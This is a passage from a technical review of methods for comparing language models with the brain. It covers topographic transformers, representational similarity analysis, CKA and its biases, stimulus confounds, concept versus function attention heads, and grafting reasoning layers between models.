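Some researchers have instead given transformers a spatial layout, which they otherwise lack. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to predict the next word while encouraging units close together on a grid to respond alike. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) did something similar for both vision and language models, with little loss of performance.

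*Topoformer* changes the connections by placing the units of its attention layers on a two-dimensional grid and letting them interact mainly with nearby ones. The researchers also had to start training with large positive weights to get clear maps. After training on ordinary text, the units formed smooth maps for whether a sentence was about something living and whether it was concrete or abstract. The model scored 75.3 on the GLUE comprehension tasks, compared with 76.9 for an equivalent model without the grid. Its main patterns of activity matched some of those in the human language network, but a standard transformer's did too, so the match doesn't depend on the layout.

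The most ambitious example is Topo-Omni, the June 2026 model from *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which already handled text, images and sound. They placed its layers on one large sheet and trained it further on captions that the original model had written for 4,364 videos. An additional term in the training objective rewarded similar responses in nearby units:

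spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between rᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units i and j, and pᵢⱼ is their closeness on the sheet, 1/(1 + distance).

The usual localizers found selective units for all three cognitive networks, but the units were much more selective for some networks than for others. The last column converts d′ into the chance that a random target text produces a higher response than a random control text, assuming normal distributions with equal variance.

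| Localizer | Units | Selectivity (d′) | Chance that the target is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 622 | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | 586 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | 598 | 0.15 | 54% |

In a separate analysis of the whole sheet, no units passed the corrected threshold of p < 0.001 for theory of mind. The researchers used that threshold for the other localizers but loosened it to 0.05 for the theory of mind localizer.

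The researchers conclude that a single spatial principle can produce brain-like organization, but their results support only the narrower claim that it groups similar units within a layout they chose. They fixed the order of the layers and gave vision, sound and language separate areas of the sheet. The selectivity came from the original model, since the same model trained without the spatial loss had selective units in similar numbers and with similar strength, but scattered over the sheet. The grouping was also much weaker for the three cognitive networks than for vision and sound. The researchers suggest that this is because they trained the sheet on videos but tested these networks with text.

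The layout makes lesions easier to compare with those in a brain. Pushing the top 10% of face-selective units away from their average response to faces nearly eliminated the model's recognition of faces but largely spared its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing 15% of these units toward that average made the model report faces in nearly every stimulus. The researchers did not run equivalent tests on the theory of mind units.

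With a map, researchers can also smooth and look for clusters again, but they need to be as careful as Eklund and colleagues were. Training made neighboring units respond alike, so even a meaningless difference between texts would tend to appear in clumps. A large cluster is evidence of a specialized region only if it is larger than the model's smoothness alone would produce. Smoothing the data adds more clumps. In the version without the spatial loss, the small clusters for human voices came mainly from the smoothing the researchers applied to imitate a scanner.

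The researchers also used Topo-Omni to look for undiscovered brain regions in people. They grouped short video segments with the model's help and checked fMRI data from 83 people who had watched the same videos. Parts of the prefrontal cortex responded more to a group of animal segments and to a group of landscape segments than to the rest. However, all 105 landscape segments came from one mountain-biking video and all 135 animal segments came from one nature documentary, so the brain regions could be responding to the music, the pace or anything else that distinguishes those two videos from the others.

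## Representational similarity analysis: comparing patterns of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only the distances between activation patterns, which stay the same under any rotation of a layer's coordinates. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* because nobody could say which unit of a computational model corresponds to which voxel or neuron. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two ways of measuring the brain. Their paper demonstrates the method with fMRI responses to pictures of objects and a range of computational models.

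### From patterns to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to compare one layer of a transformer with a brain region, or with a hypothesis about what the layer represents. The steps are:

1. Present the same n stimuli to both systems and record one activation pattern per stimulus. For a transformer, this is usually the last token's vector or the average over tokens.
2. Calculate the distance between every two patterns. The resulting n-by-n table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
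3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal. The diagonal is all zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half, so this leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances.
4. Make the other system's RDM in the same way. For a hypothesis, write the RDM by hand, for example with 0 for two sentences on the same topic and 1 for two sentences on different topics.
5. Correlate the two lists of distances. Most researchers use a rank correlation, which assumes only that larger distances in one system go with larger distances in the other.
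6. Shuffle the stimulus labels of one RDM, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

A permutation test should shuffle the stimuli rather than the individual distances. A hundred sentences give 4,950 distances, but each sentence contributes to 99 of them, so one odd sentence can shift 99 values at once. Shuffling the distances would treat them as independent and greatly exaggerate the amount of data.

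### Four sentences, two topics, two forms

Imagine a very small model with two units and these activations:

| Sentence | Topic | Form | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chef cooked the soup. | Food | Active | 5 | 1 |
| 2. The soup was cooked by the chef. | Food | Passive | 5 | 3 |
| 3. The striker kicked the ball. | Football | Active | 1 | 1 |
| 4. The ball was kicked by the striker. | Football | Passive | 1 | 4 |

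The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between sentences 1 and 4 is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The next table lists all six distances alongside two hypothesis RDMs.

| Pair | Model distance | Rank | Topic RDM | Grammar RDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.00 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.00 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4.12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.47 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5.00 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

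The Spearman rank correlation is 0.83 with the topic RDM and 0 with the grammar RDM. Because the topic RDM has only two values, 0.83 is the highest correlation possible here for a model whose six distances all differ.

The score of 0 for grammar is misleading. Among the four pairs that differ in topic, the two that share a grammatical form are closer (ranks 3 and 4) than the two that don't (ranks 5 and 6). The model does represent grammar, but with so few sentences the two hypotheses compete. No pair shares both topic and form, and the two hypothesis RDMs correlate at −0.5. A partial correlation removes the influence of topic. With M for the model, G for grammar and T for topic:

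r(M,G | T) = [r(M,G) − r(M,T) × r(G,T)] / √([1 − r(M,T)²] × [1 − r(G,T)²])

= [0 − 0.83 × (−0.5)] / √(0.314 × 0.75) ≈ 0.85

With ten sentences of each of the four kinds, the topic and grammar RDMs would correlate at only −0.03, which would nearly eliminate the problem. A larger experiment can still have it if two properties trade off against each other across the stimuli.

Four sentences are also too few for a significance test. The 24 ways to relabel them produce only three different splits into two pairs, which score 0.83, 0 and −0.83 equally often. The p-value for topic therefore can't be lower than 1/3. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) gives seven stimuli as the minimum for this test, and the accompanying software requires 20.

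They also warn that Spearman's correlation favors hand-written RDMs that predict many equal distances. In one of their simulations, it ranked two simplified category models above the true model that had generated the data. For such comparisons they recommend Kendall's τ_A, which ranked the true model first in the same simulation. It equals the number of pairs of distances that the two RDMs put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, τ_A is 8/15, or 0.53, for topic.

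### The noise ceiling

A brain RDM contains measurement noise, so even a perfect model wouldn't correlate with it at 1. Nili and colleagues estimate the score a perfect model would get, called the noise ceiling, from how well different people's RDMs agree. For the upper bound, they convert the distances to ranks, average everyone's RDMs, and correlate each person's RDM with that average. The result is a little too high because the average includes the person's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's, which gives a result that is a little too low.

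Suppose the RDMs of any two of 30 people correlate at 0.2. The lower and upper bounds of the noise ceiling are then about 0.42 and 0.48, and the RDM that all 30 share would score √0.2, or about 0.45. A model that scored 0.40 would be close to perfect, although 0.40 looks mediocre on its own.

Reaching significance is much easier than reaching the ceiling. In the simulation, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the brain data, though several correlations were very small. Nili and colleagues therefore think researchers should compare several models with each other and with the ceiling.

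Transformer activations contain no scanner noise, so a comparison between two transformers has no ceiling of this kind. A reasonable substitute would be to train the same model from several random initializations and measure how well the copies' RDMs agree.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers often use a different score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of activations with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let K = XXᵀ, so that Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the patterns for stimuli i and j, and let L be the same table for the other system. Then

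HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)]

HSIC stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from overall scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.

CKA is closely related to RSA because dot products determine distances:

dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

After centering, K can also be recovered from the table of squared distances, so the two contain the same information. The RSA and CKA scores differ because CKA uses the actual sizes of the entries instead of their ranks and includes the diagonal, which records how far each pattern lies from the average pattern.

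In the four-sentence example, CKA is 0.92 for topic and 0.36 for grammar. CKA detects the grammar effect that RSA missed, because the topic and grammar tables have a CKA of exactly 0 with each other, whereas their RDMs correlate at −0.5.

### The same activations, different scores

The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice between RSA and CKA. All the scores below come from the same eight activations.

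| Method | Topic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Euclidean distance, Kendall's τ_A | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Cosine distance, Spearman | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Cosine distance after subtracting each unit's mean, Spearman | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| CKA | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns, so it ignores their lengths. Sentences 2 and 3 share neither topic nor form, but their patterns, (5, 3) and (1, 1), point in nearly the same direction, so cosine distance makes them the closest pair. Subtracting each unit's mean moves the origin to the middle of the data and restores the original order.

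Outlier units, which have very large activations, cause a more familiar problem with cosines. With only the first two units, the cosine similarities are between 0.43 and 0.97. Adding a third unit with activations of 101, 101, 99 and 99 raises all six above 0.998. Someone who looked only at these values would conclude that the model barely distinguishes the sentences.

Standardizing solves this by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The third unit's activations become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the cosine similarities now range from −0.99 to 0.55.

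The rank order of the six pairs was in fact the same before and after standardizing, so a rank correlation would not have suffered here. An outlier does more damage when it varies a lot. In the Llama 2 model described earlier, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141, compared with about 0.3 for a typical unit. At tokens where it occurs, the expected share of the squared Euclidean distance that comes from this one coordinate is

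141² / (141² + 4,095 × 0.3²) ≈ 98%

An RDM made from those patterns would describe one unit and almost nothing else.

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) credit Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) with finding that oversized dimensions can distort distances even when they have little influence on the model's behavior. Papadimitriou and Prince avoid this distortion by ranking the coordinates within each vector and correlating the ranks, so an outlier counts only as the highest-ranked coordinate, however large it is.

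Standardizing can also introduce noise. If the third unit's activations were 101, 99, 99 and 101, a pattern unrelated to topic or form, dividing by the standard deviation would give this unit as much weight as either of the others, and the topic score would fall to 0.21. One such unit among thousands would hardly matter, but many nearly constant units could. Researchers should report scores with and without standardization, since calculating both takes almost no extra work.

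### Few stimuli and many units

CKA can be close to 1 for two sets of activations that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two models each have 4,096 units containing only independent noise. With n stimuli, their expected CKA is approximately

4,096 / (4,096 + n)

The CKA score between two sets of random patterns is 0.98 for 100 sentences and 0.29 for 10,000. When there are far more units than stimuli, random patterns are all nearly at right angles to each other. Each stimulus is then similar only to itself, so both similarity tables have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The matching diagonals raise the CKA score.

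Real activations are less extreme because units are correlated. For any two models, a researcher can find the score expected by chance by shuffling which stimulus is which in one of them. The average over all possible shuffles is

√(D_K × D_L) / (n − 1), where D_K = (Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²

D_K measures how many independent directions the activations effectively vary in. If both models' activations vary in about 20 directions and there are 100 sentences, the chance level is 20/99, or 0.20. The chance level differs between layers, so CKA can rise through a model simply because activations in its later layers vary in more directions.

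Shuffling also provides a simple way to calibrate the score:

calibrated score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

For the two 4,096-unit models and 100 sentences, a raw CKA of 0.99 becomes about 0.58. Researchers can instead use unbiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and corrects for the centering so that unrelated activations have an expected HSIC of zero.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, chose the unbiased version for this reason. The study compared the layers of OPT-2.7B, a language model, with the fMRI responses of six people to 243 sentences, and the original recordings had about 200,000 values per sentence. When Parra removed the model's information about word position by setting its positional encodings to zero, the CKA curves across layers flattened. Parra takes this as evidence that word order contributes to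 the match with the brain. That may be right, but the model had never run without positions in training, so the intervention, like zero ablation, could have disrupted much more than word order.

Standard RSA is less prone to this bias because it leaves out the diagonal and the correlation subtracts the average distance. Two RDMs of pure noise have an expected correlation of zero. But with few stimuli, the correlation varies widely around zero, so the label shuffle is still necessary.

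Brain data have another bias, since noise makes patterns look farther apart than they are. With p voxels and independent noise of variance σ² in each pattern, the expected squared distance is

d² + 2pσ²

If two patterns have a true squared distance of 100 across 1,000 voxels, and σ² is 1, the measured value will be about 2,100. Adding the same amount to every distance wouldn't change their order. But if one sentence has fewer usable scans than the rest, its pattern is noisier and it appears too far from everything else. Neuroscientists can avoid this by measuring the difference between patterns a and b in two separate sets of scans and multiplying the results:

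(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

The noise in the two sets is independent, so it averages out to zero. Transformer activations don't need this correction.

### Grammar in BERT, and vocabulary during training

RSA can also be used to study a model without brain data. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used it to look for grammatical dependencies in BERT. They asked, for example, whether the vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject. If it does, sentences with similar subjects should have similar vectors at the verb. They found that BERT's vectors reflected such dependencies more than less relevant words in the sentence.

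Papadimitriou and Prince used RSA to study how vocabulary embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first block, change during training. They analyzed 153 saved versions of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each stage of training, they compared the distances between word embeddings with people's similarity ratings and with grammatical categories. For parts of speech, for example, the hypothesis RDM had a distance of 0 between two verbs and 1 between a verb and a noun.

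The match with ratings of word meaning reached roughly its final level within the first 10,000 of Pythia's roughly 142,000 training steps. The match with most of the grammatical categories peaked at about 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. In OLMo, the match with parts of speech kept rising. The grammatical correlations were lower than those for meaning, which Papadimitriou and Prince expected because part of speech is only one of many things that distinguish words. They therefore compare these scores between stages of training and don't treat them as measures of how much grammar the embeddings contain.

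The final Pythia embeddings correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity (as between "car" and "truck") but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness (as between "car" and "road"). For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. A single "meaning" RDM would have hidden this difference.

A comparison of each stage with the end of training showed that the 100 most common words settled into their final arrangement first and kept no trace of their random starting positions. Rarer words still had some of their random starting arrangement when training ended. Two saved versions from the same run may therefore match partly because they began with the same random numbers, so a researcher should also compare versions from separate runs.

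The embeddings kept changing long after their match with meaning and grammar had leveled off. Between step 20,000 and the end, the words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The largest decrease in distance was 0.476, and the largest increase was 0.176. The grammatical RDMs largely did not capture this change because they covered only broad categories.

The study's main weakness, which Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge, is that it can't separate the effect of word type from that of word frequency. Grammatical words such as "the" settled faster than words such as "cat", but they are also far more common. The embeddings also increasingly grouped words by how common they were, so frequency could account for part of the match between the embeddings' RDM and any RDM whose categories differ in frequency.

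### Shared words and shared meaning

The four-sentence example also has a confound. Sentences 1 and 2 share both a topic and the words "chef", "cooked" and "soup", so a model that only counted shared words would match the topic RDM just as well.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, designed an fMRI experiment to separate shared words from shared meaning. They wrote 108 sentences in six families of 18. One family began with the sentence "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details such as a time or place, which introduced new words but changed the meaning little. Others swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which kept the words but changed the meaning. Thirty people read every sentence, usually four times, in a 7-tesla scanner.

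The researchers compared each person's brain RDM with those of four kinds of model. The simplest averaged the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order. The transformer score was the average across five models: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model. A graph model represented each sentence as a network of relations between its parts. For the role-based model, GPT-4 labeled who did what to whom, and the researchers compared sentences role by role, agent with agent and verb with verb.

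Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every kind of model correlated positively with the language network's RDM, and the word-average and transformer scores differed by only 0.001. Most of these pairs come from different families and share few words, so any model can distinguish them. The 918 pairs within families are a better test, so the table shows the scores for those pairs, along with each model's correlation with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 500 people.

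| Model | Correlation with language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The negative scores make sense given how the researchers built the families. Sentences with swapped roles share nearly all their words but not their meaning, while sentences with added details share fewer words but more of their meaning. Within a family, sentences with more words in common therefore tend to be less similar in meaning. If the brain's patterns depend on who did what to whom, a model that only counts words should score below zero.

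For the same reason, the transformers could still represent sentence structure despite their score of −0.045. Grammar scored zero in the four-sentence example even though it affected the distances. A transformer that represents both words and roles can score below zero if words have more influence on its distances. Fodor and colleagues also say their results don't show a failure to represent structure. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 within families, higher than any of the models in the table.

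None of the five transformers in the average is a current chatbot model, so it is weak evidence about such models. Fodor and colleagues examined Llama 3 separately, layer by layer. Within families, Llama 3's correlations were strongly negative in the first two layers, slightly positive in the next two, and moderately negative after that.

### Length, appearance and the human ratings

Sentence length was a second confound. Fodor and colleagues already controlled for the difference in length between the two sentences in a pair, but they found that any two long sentences evoked similar brain patterns, whatever they were about, while two short ones did not. Controlling for the difference in length can't remove this effect, because the difference is near zero in both cases. When they also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence, the main results were similar.

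Sentences of similar length also look similar on a screen. To test how much this affected the results, the researchers controlled for the RDM of the visual cortex. The four kinds of model kept the same order within families, but the transformers' correlations fell much more than those of the role model. In Llama 3, the layer that best matched the brain over all pairs moved from layer 2 to about layer 28. Without this control, a researcher could have concluded that one of Llama's earliest layers represents sentences most like the brain does, when the match came largely from length and appearance.

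In the published reviews of *When word order matters*, one reviewer pointed out that a transformer matched the brain better than any other model over the full set of pairs. Fodor and colleagues replied that this was no longer true after they controlled for visual similarity. The reviewer also noted that the method of comparing sentences differed between models and could change the sign of a result. Two ways of scoring the similarity of the same sentence graphs gave opposite correlations with the brain within families, one positive and one negative. The researchers accept that each score describes a model together with a similarity measure, which makes small differences between kinds of model hard to interpret.

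People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain RDM within families, which is the hardest result to explain. Unreliable ratings can't be the reason, since the average ratings from two halves of the group agreed very closely (0.954). Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

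That may be part of the answer, but it also weakens the conclusion about meaning. If the ratings reflect what the sentences mean to people, then the brain RDM within families mostly reflects something else, or is too noisy to tell. The role model's correlation of 0.070 corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation in ranks. Noise alone would tend to pull scores toward zero, so it doesn't easily explain the word-average model's −0.204. The brain patterns probably depend on more than which words a sentence contains. The study is good evidence that these five transformers arrange such sentences differently from the language network, but much weaker evidence that meaning shapes their arrangement less than it shapes people's, because the transformers came close to the role model on the ratings.

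## Does similarity show what the model uses?

A high RSA or CKA score shows that two systems arrange the same stimuli in a similar way. But they may do so for different reasons, and it is possible that neither uses the arrangement to produce its output.

Suppose one model tracks only the topic of a sentence and another tracks only its length. If every food sentence is short and every football sentence is long, the two models' RDMs match perfectly. If we keep the same models but change the sentences so that both topics have the same mix of short and long ones, the match almost disappears.

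A layer's activations can also contain structure that the rest of the model doesn't use. They might clearly separate food from football while later layers depend on other directions in those activations. The layer's RDM would then match the topic RDM even if topic had little or no effect on the next word.

### Different features, matching distances

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "mimic effect" for a match between systems that use different features, and "modulation effect" for a similarity score that depends on which stimuli the researcher chooses.

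They demonstrated both with image-recognition networks. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the added pixel classified images perfectly when it was present but did about as well as guessing without it, so they had learned little besides how to find the pixel.

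In one version, the distances between the ten pixel positions followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the test images included the pixel, the pixel network matched the ordinary network about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. The two matched much less closely when the positions followed another pattern or when the test images had no pixel. Similarly, a network that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on the unaltered images did.

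The last simulation partly answers the objection that these confounds were designed to match the target, and that such a match is unlikely to happen by accident. Its pixels were placed using only the category tree, with animate things far from inanimate ones and faces far from bodies. The resulting network matched human fMRI data as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real features such as color and texture may well follow the same tree, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in many ways.

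The simulations show that a high score can mislead, but not how often it does. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether such confounds explain the published matches between networks and brains.

Dujmović and colleagues also discuss defenses of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, and Kriegeskorte and Wei, point out that RSA ignores how information is spread over neurons, which is useful because a later area that reads the whole pattern may depend only on its geometry. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but reply that RSA also ignores which properties of the stimulus produced the geometry. Some researchers go further and define a representation by its similarities to other representations, so that two systems with the same geometry have the same representations. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match still depends on which stimuli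 are tested, and that most neuroscientists want to answer a different question, such as whether the visual system recognizes objects by their shape or by their shine.

The defenders seem right about what a later layer *could* read from a pattern. That doesn't settle what it does read.

*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a later paper by the same group, recommends choosing stimuli in which the candidate features vary independently. Fodor and colleagues did this by swapping the roles in a sentence while keeping its words. Another remedy is to remove the confound statistically. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes regressing the similarity of the raw inputs out of both tables before comparing them. This only helps with confounds that the researcher has thought to measure,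 so controlling for shared words, for example, wouldn't remove the effect of sentence length.

Even without a confound in the stimuli, RSA can misrepresent what networks compute. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks, each trained to output two known features. The similarity scores did not depend only on which features the networks shared, because a network can represent one feature more strongly than the other even when it computes both.

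Geometry can still be related to behavior. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that CKA between two language models predicted how they behaved together in games, more strongly than four other factors did. In one game, however, CKA was not a significant predictor, while a difference in the models' behavior was. This is a correlation across pairs of models, so it can't show that shared geometry causes the shared behavior.

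### Different distances, same function

A low similarity score can mislead too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that respond to compass directions. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative.

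If the units prefer north, east, south and west, each of those four stimuli activates only one unit, and all six distances between the patterns are 1.41. Rotating every preferred direction by 45 degrees makes each stimulus activate two units at 0.71. Neighboring directions, such as north and east, share one of these units, so their distance falls to 1.00. Opposite directions are still 1.41 apart.

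A later layer with suitable weights can recover the direction perfectly from either version. But a hypothesis RDM in which neighboring directions are more alike would match the second version perfectly, while its correlation with the first would be undefined because all the distances there are equal. Turning the preferred directions changes the distances because the units set negative values to zero, whereas rotating the activation vectors would leave the distances unchanged.

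The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Language has fewer exact symmetries of this kind, so it is unclear how much the problem matters for language models.

### Concept heads and function heads

Researchers can check whether the parts of a transformer with the right geometry also drive its output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson did this for attention heads in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), using Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

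The prompts covered seven relations between words, including antonyms (hot, cold), categories (apple, fruit) and causes (rain, wet). Each gave a few examples of one relation and then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

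The researchers gave every head two scores. For the RSA score, they measured how similar the head's outputs were across prompts, then compared those similarities with a hypothesis matrix that grouped prompts by relation, whatever their format. For the causal score, they used activation patching. They scrambled the examples in the prompts so that the pairs no longer shared a relation (house → cold, eagle → small), replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

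No head ranked in the top five on both scores in any model. The last column below is the expected overlap between two random sets of 100 heads, which is 100² divided by the number of heads in the model.

| Model | Attention heads | Shared heads in top 20 | Shared heads in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
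| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are largely distinct. This is right for the highest-ranked heads, which matter most because nearly all the others have causal scores close to zero. But the overlap in the top 100 is about three to seven times what chance would produce, so the two properties are related.

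The researchers then used each set to steer the models. They summed the average outputs of the top few heads in each set, which gave a "concept vector" for the RSA heads and a "function vector" for the causal heads. The test prompts contained three antonym examples followed by two English-to-French translations. Given "salty" as the next word, the 70-billion-parameter Llama ranked the French translation (49%) above "sweet" (2%). The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector taken from antonym prompts in each format.

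| Format of the antonym prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The pattern was similar for other relations. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but when the formats differed, they often pushed the model toward the original format, such as a French answer or the bracket before an option letter. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

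The steering results are more informative than the finding that concept vectors cluster by relation across formats. The heads were selected for this clustering, so that finding was largely guaranteed, whereas steering was tested on new prompts.

It is less clear whether the models normally use the concept heads. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so steering shows that later layers can respond to an amplified concept vector, but doesn't show that they respond to one at its usual strength. With no examples in the prompt, concept vectors had very little effect. Because patching within a format might have favored format-specific heads, the researchers also patched outputs from one format into another. In the larger Llama model, this again found some of the top five function heads and none of the top five concept heads. However, patching from open-ended prompts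 into multiple-choice ones never raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02, so those cases could hardly have identified any head.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation while function heads carry it out, or that concept heads might be a backup. Patching one head at a time would miss a contribution that several concept heads make together. A better test would be to silence all the concept heads on ordinary prompts and compare the effect with that of silencing a matched set of other heads. The study is strong evidence that RSA alone is a poor way to find the heads that matter most for an answer, but weaker evidence that the model does not use the heads RSA finds.

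### From a cortical gradient to a graft

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) also started from similarity but intervened on weights. They borrowed cortical gradient analysis, which arranges brain regions along a continuous axis by how similar their connections to the rest of the brain are. During childhood and adolescence, the main axis shifts from one dominated by sensory and motor areas to one that separates those areas from association cortex, which combines information from many sources. The researchers asked whether training a language model to reason changes its organization in a similar way.

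They analyzed pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained for reasoning from the same starting weights:

1. Record activations at 11 sites in each layer, such as the queries, keys and values in attention and several stages of the feed-forward layer. A model with 32 layers has 352 sites.
2. Calculate CKA between every two sites in the same model, using the same tokens. This matrix takes the place of functional connectivity, the table of correlations between the activity of different brain regions.
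3. Keep the largest 10% of entries in each row and measure how similar the rows are. Two sites then have a high affinity W if they resemble the same other sites.
4. Apply diffusion-map embedding. Imagine a walker who steps from site u to site v with probability P, which is the affinity between them divided by the sum of u's affinities. The solutions of Pψ = λψ give each site a coordinate. After discarding a trivial solution in which every coordinate is the same, the one with the largest λ is the principal gradient. Sites that the walker moves between easily have similar coordinates.
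5. Align the two models' gradients, average the 11 sites in each layer, and calculate how far each layer ℓ has moved:

|Δ_ℓ| = |g_ℓ(reasoning) − g_ℓ(base)|

The overall shape of the gradient barely changed, but some layers moved more than others. After smoothing the movement values, the researchers selected the longest run of neighboring layers in each pair that had moved at least 70% as far as the layer that moved most. These spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers. The median correlation between movement and weight change was −0.014, so the spans weren't simply the layers whose weights had changed most.

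The researchers then copied all the weights in the span from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, with no further training. They tested the resulting model on MATH-87, a set of 87 mathematics problems that they had also used to find the span, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with layers numbered from zero.

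| Model family and size | Span | Share of layers | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 | 35% | +3.8 | +9.2 | +11.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 | 25% | +0.8 | +5.6 | +7.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 | 21% | +0.8 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 | 25% | +6.9 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 | 15% | +3.8 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 | 15% | +3.1 | −0.6 | +4.2 |
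| Average (95% interval) | | | +3.2 (0.8 to 5.6) | +4.2 (1.8 to 6.6) | +5.1 (1.2 to 9.1) |

The intervals reflect only the variation across three rounds of generating answers with the same models and problems. Treating the six models as a sample instead gives similar intervals for MATH-87 and AIME 2025, but an interval of about −0.5 to 8.8 for AIME 2024. On the 413 problems from the same source that the researchers had not used to find the spans, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five models and fell by 1.0 point in Ministral 14B.

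### Would other layers have worked as well?

To test whether the position mattered, Lee and colleagues grafted spans of the same width from other positions in the reasoning models. The selected span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, though the interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight. Grafts that didn't overlap the selected span lowered accuracy on average, so part of the selected span's advantage is that grafting it does less harm. Models still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before a graft at the selected span, compared with 82.2% for a graft with no overlap.

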